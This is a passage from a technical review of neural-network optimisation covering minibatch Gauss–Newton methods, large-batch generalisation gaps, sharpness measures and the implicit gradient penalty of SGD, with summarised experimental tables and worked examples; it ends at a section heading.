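With the smallest weight change, each step reduces the remaining error by 20%. With equal shares, each step increases it by 25%, because correcting the output for one example changes the output for the other by a larger amount. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. If both examples are in the same batch, only one weight change fits them both, and Gauss–Newton finds it in one step.

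This resembles the pattern in the experiments, including the failure of smaller learning rates. It also shows that fitting each batch in a lazy model need not cause a stall under the standard method. In a linear model that can fit all the data, the smallest-change step moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the current batch, which never takes them further from a perfect fit. The resemblance doesn't prove that equal shares caused the stall in RevMLPs, whose layers are much wider than one weight. Running both versions on a network small enough for the standard one to be practical would help determine whether they did.

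The evidence on damping is also incomplete. Wadia and colleagues had found that damping could make Gauss–Newton generalise better than gradient descent. The reversible method inverts the network exactly, so the full Jacobian is hard to damp. Buffelli and colleagues could damp only the part that relates each layer's weights to its activations, so their failed attempt is weak evidence about ordinary damped Gauss–Newton.

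### Small steps and small starting weights

Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023) found earlier, in *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, that exact Gauss–Newton can learn good features. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units on 500 examples. Each input consisted of ten random values, and a small "teacher" network with five hidden units supplied the labels. They used full batches and very light damping, and generally trained until the error was close to zero, so neither minibatch noise nor a large difference in training loss complicates most of the comparison.

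The size of the initial weights determined whether the features changed. With large initial weights, Gauss–Newton and gradient descent both reached about the same test error as a model whose hidden layer was frozen at its random initial values. With small initial weights, both reached a lower test error than that model, which means they had learned useful features.

Arbel and colleagues measured feature quality by freezing the hidden layer, refitting the output layer exactly and computing the test error. By this measure, gradient descent learned better features with larger steps, up to the point where training diverged, whereas Gauss–Newton learned better features with smaller steps. The best learning rate for feature quality was 100 for gradient descent and 0.01 for Gauss–Newton. Gauss–Newton sometimes learned better features than gradient descent.

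Large Gauss–Newton steps may do badly because the output layer's weights started at zero, so at first no change in the hidden layer could affect the predictions. A full Gauss–Newton step with negligible damping therefore fits the training data by changing only the output layer, leaving no error for the hidden layer to learn from. With small steps, most of the error remains when the hidden layer starts to change.

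Early in these slow runs, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the test error after refitting fell steadily. The hidden layer's features were improving before the output layer had fitted to them. Getting good features therefore meant losing much of Gauss–Newton's speed, and with the smallest steps the test loss without refitting remained high because the output layer was still poorly fitted.

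Buffelli and colleagues tried smaller steps and smaller starting weights in their deeper networks and saw no such benefit. However, they were trying to fix a stall that appeared with minibatches, whereas Arbel and colleagues used full batches throughout. The results conflict only if smaller steps and starting weights should also help deeper networks trained with minibatches.

Earlier work by Ishikawa and Karakida on K-FAC and Shampoo gives rules for keeping wide networks out of the lazy regime. Under these rules, the change in each hidden unit's activation stays about the same size as the network gets wider. This requires the output layer's initial weights to shrink in proportion to 1/M, where M is the width, rather than the usual 1/√M.

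The learning rates must also change with width, by an amount that depends on the optimiser. If the width increases fourfold, the required changes are:

| Optimiser | Input-layer learning rate | Hidden-layer learning rate | Output-layer learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | × 4 | Unchanged | ÷ 4 |
| Shampoo | × 2 | Unchanged | ÷ 2 |
| K-FAC | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

K-FAC's preconditioner already rescales the layers correctly, so only its damping needs adjusting. A common rule for setting the damping works in the hidden layers but gives the wrong size in the input and output layers, so the features change less as the network gets wider. Ishikawa and Karakida corrected this by tying the damping to the size of each layer's activations and gradients. They confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the features of a fully connected and a convolutional network then changed by similar amounts at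 different widths, and they report better generalisation with their scaling.

They also extended the rules to Gauss–Newton without the K-FAC approximation. Using curvature therefore need not cause lazy training, which may result from settings that don't suit the network's width. Buffelli and colleagues varied the learning rate, starting weights and damping in separate experiments, so they didn't test whether scaling all three together would have helped.

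### Minibatch Gauss–Newton that does not stall

In *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Buffelli and colleagues. Their method also solves the Gauss–Newton equations exactly on each minibatch, but uses the standard solution and includes damping. It uses an identity to replace the huge curvature matrix with a much smaller one. For a batch of 128 examples with one output each, the small matrix is 128 by 128, whatever the size of the network.

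They compared the method with SGD and Adam on four prediction tasks, with ten random seeds per task and a search over learning rates for each optimiser. The table shows results on test data.

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam | Exact Gauss–Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Error | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| Superconductors | Error | 13.79 | 12.05 | 11.96 |
| Diamond prices | Error | 1,009 | 947 | 841 |
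| Film reviews | Accuracy | 80.9% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

Gauss–Newton had the best score on every task, but its lead over Adam on the first two was much smaller than the variation between seeds. On diamond prices the lead was larger, at 107, but the standard deviation was about 130 for both methods. Korbit and colleagues also tuned momentum and a step-size search for Gauss–Newton, options they did not list for the SGD and Adam baselines. The results support their claim that it matched or beat the other methods, but do not show that it generalises much better. In two reinforcement-learning tasks with neural networks, no optimiser had a clear advantage.

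These networks had only 4,449 parameters and trained on datasets of more than 20,000 examples, so they were not over-parameterised. The results are therefore weak evidence about which of many perfect fits Gauss–Newton would choose. They are more informative about the stall. The networks still had far more parameters than the 128 examples in each batch, so a step could fit its own batch very closely at the expense of the others, yet training succeeded. Unlike the RevMLP experiments, these used full damping, the standard solution and a much smaller network, and any of these could explain the different outcome.

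Minibatch Gauss–Newton uses the same examples to compute the gradient and the matrix that multiplies it, so errors in the two are correlated. As a result, the average minibatch step generally differs from the full-batch step, unlike in SGD. Reducing the batch size therefore changes the average direction of training as well as adding noise. Korbit and colleagues suggest that a version of their method could remove the correlation, but it would require more computation.

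*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) analyses another option, a damped method that adds each batch's curvature matrix to a running total. After 1,000 similar batches, the total curvature in a direction they all share is about 1,000 times that of a single batch, so the newest batch can move the weights only a little in that direction. This prevents the method from refitting the network to every new batch.

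For wide networks that stay near their starting weights (the lazy regime), Cayci proved that the average training loss approaches the best value available in that region, apart from an error that shrinks with width. The bound includes both the damping strength λ and 1/λ, so very weak or very strong damping loosens it. A separate bound on the generalisation gap is tighter when the smallest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix stays large during training. These results show that Gauss–Newton is compatible with minibatches in the lazy regime, at least for this version of the method, but because both bounds are upper bounds, they don't show that it generalises better than SGD.

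### Approximate methods on CIFAR-10

Minibatches can also help methods that use less exact curvature information. In *Minibatching Offers Improved Generalization Performance for Second Order Optimizers*, Silk, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with SGD, L-BFGS and Fletcher–Reeves. L-BFGS estimates curvature from how the gradient changed over recent steps. Fletcher–Reeves, which they count as second-order, combines each gradient with the previous search direction.

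They trained for 100 epochs with randomly chosen combinations of settings and recorded the highest test accuracy in each run. They calculated their averages on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows these converted back to percentages.

| Batch size | Batches in 100 epochs | SGD | Fletcher–Reeves | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 59.6% | 69.1% | 75.4% |
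| 5,000 | 1,000 | 56.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| 25,000 | 200 | 52.7% | 50.8% | 52.9% |
| 50,000 (full batch) | 100 | 49.8% | 48.9% | 43.9% |

All three optimisers did best with the smallest batches. L-BFGS lost 32 points between the smallest batch and the full batch, more than the other two. With batches of 100, the differences between the optimisers were not statistically significant, though results varied less between settings for L-BFGS and Fletcher–Reeves than for SGD.

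Silk and colleagues interpret the trend as evidence that minibatching also regularises second-order methods. However, the full-batch networks may simply not have finished learning the training data, since they processed only 100 batches, compared with 50,000 at the smallest batch size. Without matched training losses, the experiment can't separate regularisation by noise from the benefit of more steps. The averages also include poorly chosen settings, so they show how an optimiser performs without much tuning rather than what it can achieve. The small-batch results are still relevant to the stall because they show that a method can use curvature information on minibatches without falling behind SGD.

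Developers can also try to change which solution a second-order method finds. *SASSHA* (2025) combines approximate second-order optimisation with sharpness-aware training, which favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. This builds the preference for flat regions into the algorithm instead of relying on minibatch noise to supply it. Better results from such a method would show that the combination is useful, but not that earlier second-order methods generalised badly because of sharpness.

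*When and Why Muon Wins* (Tao, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) found no lasting difference between Muon and SGD with momentum when training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs. Muon reduced the training loss and improved test accuracy faster during the first half of training. SGD caught up after the learning rate dropped at epoch 80, and both finished with nearly the same training loss and a test accuracy of about 91.5%. Because the training losses also matched, this is a fairer test of generalisation than the RevMLP comparison. It is evidence against the view that strong preconditioning always harms image classifiers, though it covers only one small network.

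Tao and colleagues explain the vanishing gap by the structure of the minibatch noise. For each weight matrix they measured how evenly the noise was spread across directions. If s₁, …, s_m are the noise levels in m directions, their measure is

χ = m(s₁² + … + s_m²)/(s₁ + … + s_m)².

χ equals 1 when the noise is equal in all directions and m when it is all in one direction. In ResNet-20, χ never exceeded 1.82, whereas it was above 70 in parts of a 1.34-billion-parameter language model. According to the theory, Muon's advantage in the number of steps is proportional to m × χ when noise dominates, so it should be much smaller for ResNet-20 than for the language models, where Muon did far better.

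The theory doesn't fully account for the tie, however. ResNet-20's weight matrices have m between 16 and 64, so Muon would still have a large advantage in the worst case if the noise were perfectly even. That prediction concerns how quickly an optimiser can reach a small gradient on the hardest possible problem, and CIFAR-10 may be much easier. It also doesn't cover test accuracy once both optimisers have fitted the data equally well.

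## Large batches, sharp minima and the generalisation gap

The idea that flat minima generalise well predates the dispute over batch size and began as an argument about description length. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays small. A network in such a region still fits the training data after its weights are heavily rounded, so it can be described in few bits. According to the minimum description length principle, models with short descriptions tend to generalise better, so networks at flat minima should overfit less.

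To count the bits, they drew a box around the weights, in which each weight wᵢ can move by ±Δᵢ without pushing the error above a tolerance. Describing the weights takes −Σ log₂ Δᵢ bits, plus a constant. If each of 1,000 weights can move by ±0.1 instead of ±0.001, the description is about 6,600 bits shorter.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber regularised explicitly, by adding this penalty to the loss. On a small classification task with noisy labels, where the lowest possible error was 9.27%, ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks trained with the penalty from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. The result shows that looking for flat minima can help, but it doesn't show that SGD favours them. To justify the penalty, they also assume that a good model of the data doesn't need exact weights, which is close to assuming that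 good solutions are flat. The longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), puts the argument in Bayesian terms.

### The large-batch experiments

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, connected the flatness of minima to batch size. They trained six networks with Adam on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the TIMIT speech recordings. Small batches had 256 examples, and large ones had 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. They ran each setting five times, training until the loss stopped improving.

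Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues required too much computation, so they searched for the highest training loss in a small box around each solution. Each weight w could move by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001 in the results below. Their sharpness measure is 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss. If the original loss is near zero, a sharpness of 200 means that moving the weights by little more than 0.001 each can raise the loss by about 2.

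| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
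| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so underfitting explains little of the gap. The small-batch weights ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as the large-batch weights.

Keskar and colleagues also trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved its weights after each one, and started a large-batch run from each set of saved weights. Runs that started from the first few epochs still ended in sharp minima and generalised no better than large-batch training alone. Runs that started later ended in flatter minima with higher test accuracy. Large-batch training could therefore stay near a good solution once small-batch training had come close to one.

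Keskar and colleagues found that large batches went together with lower test accuracy and greater sharpness. They suggest that minibatch noise causes the difference by pushing the weights out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough for them to stay in. Later sections derive ways noise could do this. The experiments don't isolate the effect of noise, because a larger batch also meant fewer updates per epoch at the same learning rate. In the saved-weights experiment, the later starting points had likewise received more small-batch updates.

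Their own attempted remedies weaken the evidence for a link between sharpness and accuracy. With shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, but the large-batch sharpness was still 469. They also tried taking several small steps on each large batch, with a penalty for moving far. On TIMIT, this raised large-batch accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, while sharpness rose from 311 to 928.

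A similar gap appeared in large-batch runs with SGD and with adaQN, a method that estimates curvature from past steps, so it was not specific to Adam.

### More updates and larger steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large batches generalise worse because they leave time for too few updates. They used SGD with momentum, small batches of 128 or 256, and large batches of 4,096, and made three changes one after another:

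1. They raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, which is a factor of 5.7 between 128 and 4,096. This keeps the noise covariance of each step, η²Σ/B, the same.
2. They changed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the batch. "Ghost" batch normalisation computes these statistics over groups of 128 examples, however large the batch is.
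3. They trained for as many updates as the small-batch run, which means up to 32 times as many epochs.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | With higher learning rate | With ghost normalisation too | With equal updates too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
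| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

For ResNet-44, the higher learning rate recovered about half of the 6.7-point gap, and ghost normalisation recovered another 1.2 points. Using an equal number of updates closed the rest. Of the six networks, only the wide ResNet still had a deficit, of 0.13 points.

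These results show that large batches need not generalise worse, but they don't show that noise is unnecessary, because the final runs had as many steps as the small-batch runs and about as much noise per step. Hoffer and colleagues also tried restoring the noise without enlarging the average step, by multiplying each example's gradient by a random factor with a mean of 1. This worked about as well as raising the learning rate, which suggests that at least part of the gain from the higher learning rate came from noise.

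Hoffer et al. explained why the number of updates matters by arguing that the weights' distance from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the distance covered in 1,000 steps would therefore take a million steps. They compared training to a random walk over a rugged landscape whose wide minima lie far from the start. But they later noted that the same logarithmic growth appears in logistic regression on separable data, where the loss is convex and so has no barriers to cross. The growth alone is therefore weak evidence for the random-walk account.

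Matching the number of updates also gives up the main advantage of large batches, which is finishing in fewer steps. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, kept that advantage on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, for 90 epochs at every batch size, which took about 450,000 updates with batches of 256 and 14,000 with batches of 8,192. They increased the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, using a warm-up to raise it gradually over the first five epochs.

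| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | None | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | Gradual | 23.74% |

The remaining gap of 0.14 points is about as large as the variation between runs. Without warm-up, training error was also about 2 points higher, so the worse validation score came mainly from poor optimisation. The deeper ResNet-101 still had a gap of 0.28 points. At batch sizes above 8,192, validation error rose and the training curves also fell behind. Above 65,536, training diverged.

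The linear rule also keeps the noise added over an epoch about the same. When η and B both grow 32-fold, the noise covariance of each step, η²Σ/B, also grows 32-fold, but each epoch has 1/32 as many steps.

The square-root rule did badly on ImageNet, but Hoffer and colleagues found that it worked better than the linear rule on CIFAR-10. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, avoided both rules by tuning the learning rate, momentum and any decay schedule separately at each batch size. They trained 168,160 models with plain SGD and two forms of momentum, and found no evidence that larger batches necessarily generalise worse. The best learning rates did not consistently follow either rule.

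Much of the earlier disagreement arose because researchers limited training in different ways. Small batches did better when the number of epochs was fixed, because they allowed more updates, while large batches did better when the number of updates was fixed, because they covered more data. When Shallue and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until more training barely helped, the differences between batch sizes were too small to distinguish from chance. This took millions of steps with small batches or thousands of epochs with large ones. Keskar and colleagues may therefore have stopped some of their large-batch runs too early, even though the loss seemed to have settled.

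One of the gaps that Shallue and colleagues found does seem to come from too little regularisation. With batches above 16,384, ResNet-50 could not reach 25% validation error on ImageNet within the training budget until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Smoothing cut the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. It also reduced overfitting, which is consistent with the idea that small-batch noise regularises. A stronger L2 penalty and added Gaussian gradient noise had failed to control the overfitting. But Gaussian noise doesn't necessarily have the same covariance as minibatch noise, so minibatch noise could still have an effect.

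### One function, two levels of sharpness

The other objection to Keskar and colleagues' account is about sharpness itself. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a ReLU network, like the uv model in the opening section, can be rescaled into equivalent versions that are arbitrarily sharper. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change.

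The network f(x) = v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) has one hidden unit. With weights w = (1, 2) and v = 1, it exactly fits a single training example with input (1, 2) and label 5. Under the loss ½(f − 5)², the Hessian at a perfect fit has one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals the squared length of the gradient of f with respect to (w₁, w₂, v). That gradient is (v, 2v, w₁ + 2w₂) = (1, 2, 5), so the sharpness is 1 + 4 + 25 = 30.

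Now let c = 10, so that w = (10, 20) and v = 0.1. The network gives the same output as before on every input, but the gradient of f is now (0.1, 0.2, 50) and the sharpness is about 2,500.

This change affects other measures of flatness differently. Keskar and colleagues' measure lets large weights move further, which offsets part of the rescaling, so it rises about 11-fold while the Hessian's eigenvalue rises 83-fold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box gets larger, which makes the rescaled network flatter by their measure. The box's two sides for the incoming weights grow tenfold and its side for the outgoing weight shrinks tenfold, so its volume is ten times greater.

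The objection doesn't show that ordinary training produces such lopsided networks, so sharpness may still predict generalisation among the networks that SGD finds.

### Sharpness that ignores the choice of parameters

A sharpness measure that gives the same value for every parameterisation of a function would avoid the problem. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes tr(F⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian and F is the Fisher matrix from the opening section. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum of the loss F becomes J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹ and H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹. The product F⁻¹H therefore becomes JF⁻¹HJ⁻¹, which has the same trace.

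Their main theorem is that SGD favours minima where this trace is small. They assume that F is positive definite, that every minimum has zero training loss, that the gradient noise has covariance (η/B)F, and that loss barriers separate the minima. These assumptions conflict. If the average loss is zero and no example's loss can be negative, every example's loss is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so there is no minibatch noise at these minima. A positive definite F also rules out the ReLU networks in the objection, because rescaling a unit changes the weights without changing any prediction, which gives F a zero eigenvalue.

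Inverting only the nonzero eigenvalues makes the measure usable but can also make it uninformative. Under squared error, the Fisher matrix on the training inputs equals the Hessian at any perfect fit, so the trace is just the number of nonzero eigenvalues. In the ReLU example, the trace is 1 for every value of c.

The proof has further problems. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the probability they calculate for each minimum depends on H alone, and that F enters only when they rewrite the formula. Their bound on the generalisation gap also shrinks as their sharpness measure grows, but they conclude the opposite from it.

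Their experiments use a damped, diagonal estimate of F, which is only approximately independent of the parameters. On MNIST, the new measure was about 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace in every configuration they summarise, so both measures ranked the networks in the same order. Larger batches in the MNIST experiments gave sharper and slightly less accurate networks, as Keskar and colleagues would predict.

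On CIFAR-10, sharpness was a poor guide to accuracy. These are their results for SGD with a batch size of 128:

| Learning rate | tr(F⁻¹H), estimated | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

The flattest network was the least accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at high learning rates. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that sharpness is a useful measure only after other evidence has shown that training went well. Networks trained with batches of 32 were also flatter but less accurate than those trained with batches of 128 (77.3% against 80.3%).

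*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a sharpness measure based on the entropy of the Hessian. It treats independence from rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure. Measures that are unaffected by rescaling can still differ in how well they track generalisation.

### Second-order methods at large batch sizes

Second-order methods often use large batches, so comparisons with small-batch SGD can have the same flaws as the early large-batch experiments. Hoffer and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in the number of updates could produce much of the full-batch deficit in the earlier L-BFGS tests, even if using curvature information did no harm. The adaQN runs suggest that a second-order method can show a large-batch gap that has little to do with its preconditioner.

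The linear learning-rate rule is hard to transfer to second-order methods. On a quadratic loss, an exact Newton step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η, so η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step and any η above 2 diverges. A method that already works near η = 1 therefore cannot raise its learning rate 32-fold to match a 32-fold larger batch. Its noise per epoch must fall as the batch grows, whereas Goyal and colleagues kept it roughly constant for SGD.

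Full-batch gradient descent has a similar limit. Under the linear rule, moving from batches of 128 to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would require a learning rate 391 times higher, and on ImageNet the rule failed well before that factor. Even if such a rate were stable, there would be no minibatch noise for it to amplify. Goyal and colleagues' largest successful batch for ResNet-50 was 0.6% of the training set, and Hoffer and colleagues' CIFAR batches were 8% of theirs, so neither result shows that a network generalises equally well without minibatch noise. A later section covers full-batch runs that close the gap by other means.

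Comparing the sharpness of networks trained with different optimisers can also be misleading. A preconditioner changes how far each layer's weights move, so SGD and a second-order method could learn similar functions with differently scaled layers. In the ReLU example, two networks that differ only in the scale of their layers have sharpness values of 30 and 2,500.

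## Minibatch noise as a hidden penalty on gradients

Keskar and colleagues suggested that small-batch training finds flatter minima because noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins. Later work derived a different mechanism: training behaves as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients. Part of this penalty comes from the finite step size, and the rest comes from differences between minibatch gradients.

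### The penalty from finite steps

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) compares gradient descent with gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L, the smooth path that descent would follow if its steps were infinitely small. A descent step of size η roughly matches the flow over a time η, but it uses the starting gradient throughout instead of updating it continuously.

1. The second derivative of θ along the flow is H∇L, where H is the Hessian. A Taylor expansion therefore puts the flow at θ − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L after a time η, ignoring terms of order η³.
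2. Gradient descent lands at θ − η∇L instead, so it misses the flow by (η²/2)H∇L.
3. Suppose the flow of a slightly different loss, L + ηR, does land there. The new term moves the end point by −η²∇R, so ∇R must equal ½H∇L.
4. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so R = ¼‖∇L‖².

Gradient descent therefore stays close to the gradient flow of

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

For L = θ²/2 and η = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies θ by 0.9. Gradient flow for time η multiplies θ by 0.9048 on L and by 0.9003 on the modified loss, which is much closer to the gradient step.

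The penalty exists only relative to gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which gives a method for measuring the penalty's coefficient, notes that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L would give a difference of zero.

In the earlier uv model, with loss L = ½(uv − 1)², the modified loss is L × [1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)]. At a minimum, u² + v² is the sharpness, so for a given loss the penalty is larger near sharp minima than near flat ones. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², which moves the weights towards the flattest minima. Starting from (3, 1), gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 8.25, and gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends at 7.94.

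Barrett and Dherin simulated nearly the same model and also found flatter minima with larger learning rates. They report that a strong explicit penalty lowered the error on a test point too. But every perfect fit in this model makes the same prediction at that point, so any difference in error must come from runs that had not fully converged.

### The penalty from disagreement between batches

The same argument applies to a single SGD step. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that a step on one batch follows the gradient flow of that batch's loss plus η/4 times its squared gradient norm. This result doesn't cover a sequence of steps, because each step changes the next batch's gradient. Smith, Dherin and colleagues therefore analysed a whole epoch of m batches in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). Let g_k and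 H_k be the gradient and Hessian of batch k at the start of the epoch.

1. A step on batch k moves the weights by −ηg_k, which changes the gradient of any later batch j by about −ηH_jg_k. Over the epoch, the weights move by −ηΣg_k, plus η²H_jg_k for every pair in which k comes before j.
2. Over all possible orders of the batches, k comes before j half the time. The average of the second part is therefore η²/2 times the sum of H_jg_k over all pairs with j ≠ k. This equals (η²/2)(m²H∇L − ΣH_kg_k).
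3. Gradient flow over a time mη already includes the term with H∇L. The remainder, −(η²/2)ΣH_kg_k, is the gradient of −(η²/4)Σ‖g_k‖².
4. A penalty of (η/4m)Σ‖g_k‖², acting over a time mη, would produce exactly this remainder.

On average, SGD therefore follows the flow of L plus η/4 times the mean squared gradient of the batches. That mean is the squared full gradient plus the variance between batches. With N training examples and batches of B, the modified loss is on average

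L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) × (N − B)/(N − 1) × tr Σ,

where Σ is again the covariance of single-example gradients. The last term grows roughly as η/B and disappears when the batch is the whole training set.

Suppose the training set has two examples, whose gradients at some point are +1 and −1, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The full gradient is 0, so the full-batch penalty is 0. With batches of one example, both squared gradients are 1, so the penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025.

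To see what this penalty does, suppose the two losses are 1 + ab and 1 − ab, and training starts at a = 1, b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients in b are +1 and −1, and those in a are zero. The average loss is 1 everywhere, so full-batch gradient descent never moves. SGD steps on the first example to (1, −0.1) and then on the second to (0.99, 0). After 100 epochs, a has fallen to 0.37 and the penalty has fallen from 0.025 to about 0.003. SGD has moved to a region where the two examples' gradients differ less, even though the average loss is the same there. This effect doesn't depend on randomness, since either order of the examples leads to the same point. It comes from taking finite steps on examples whose gradients differ.

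The formula also explains the linear learning-rate rule that Goyal and colleagues used on ImageNet. When B is well below the noise scale tr Σ/‖∇L‖², the variance term dominates, and raising η and B by the same factor leaves it unchanged. At larger batch sizes, the first penalty dominates. It depends on η but not on B, so the rule should fail.

### Assumptions and a limit at exact fits

The derivation assumes that mη is small, which is rarely true. In one of Smith and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate with batches of 32 was 1/64, which makes mη about 24. They call the assumption extreme and accept that higher-order terms may matter in practice. The theory also doesn't cover learning rates near the edge of instability, where the weights oscillate.

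Smith and colleagues' result describes an average over batch orders, and a single run can differ from that average by an amount comparable to the penalty's effect. They show that a second epoch with the same batches in reverse order cancels this difference. They also assume that SGD uses each example exactly once per epoch.

In over-parameterised networks, the penalty can't rank interpolating solutions, because at an exact fit every example's gradient is zero and so is the penalty. It can only change the path training takes, which may lead to a different solution, as in the uv model. In linear regression, training from zero weights reaches the same solution with or without the penalty, because the penalty's gradient is a combination of training inputs. Adding fresh noise to the labels at each step would keep the gradients from vanishing, as the next section discusses.

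As Barrett and Dherin point out, the full-batch penalty also does not help training escape a poor local minimum, because the full gradient is zero there too. The minibatch penalty can help if the gradients of individual examples still differ at that point.

### Adding the penalty explicitly

If the hidden penalty improves generalisation, adding it to the loss should help when the learning rate is too small to produce it. The penalty's gradient contains H∇L, the product of the Hessian and the loss gradient. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes computing such terms either by differentiating through the gradient (double backpropagation) or by comparing gradients at two nearby points.

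Barrett and Dherin first varied only the learning rate. Among fully connected networks that fitted MNIST perfectly, those trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. This was also true with full batches, where only the finite-step penalty can act. They then added an explicit penalty to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 512, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%. They describe this as an initial demonstration.

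They also say that larger networks get more of this regularisation, but that is partly a matter of definition. They divide the squared gradient norm by the number of parameters and multiply the coefficient by the same number, so the product is (η/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size.

Smith and colleagues trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, a constant learning rate and no momentum. On the ordinary loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, 16 times the best for training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹ and added λ/4 times the mean squared norm of the batch gradients to the loss. The best λ was also 2⁻⁶, as the theory predicts. With that penalty, a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was best for both training and test accuracy, so large steps no longer had a separate benefit for generalisation.

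This network did not consistently reach 100% training accuracy, so the penalty could still differ between its end points. A fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, which fit its training data perfectly, is a better test for over-parameterised models. There the penalty again helped about as much as a larger learning rate, but the best λ was eight times the best learning rate, so the theory correctly predicted that the penalty would help but not how large λ should be.

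In another experiment, Smith and colleagues separated the step size from the amount of noise by taking n small steps of size α on each batch before moving to the next. To first order this equals one step of size nα, with the same noise, but the predicted penalty is proportional to α alone. On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, despite 16 times as many updates. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on α rather than nα, though the best accuracy was similar for every n. Both results fit the hidden penalty better than the view that the variance of the updates regularises.

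### Which penalty closes the large-batch gap

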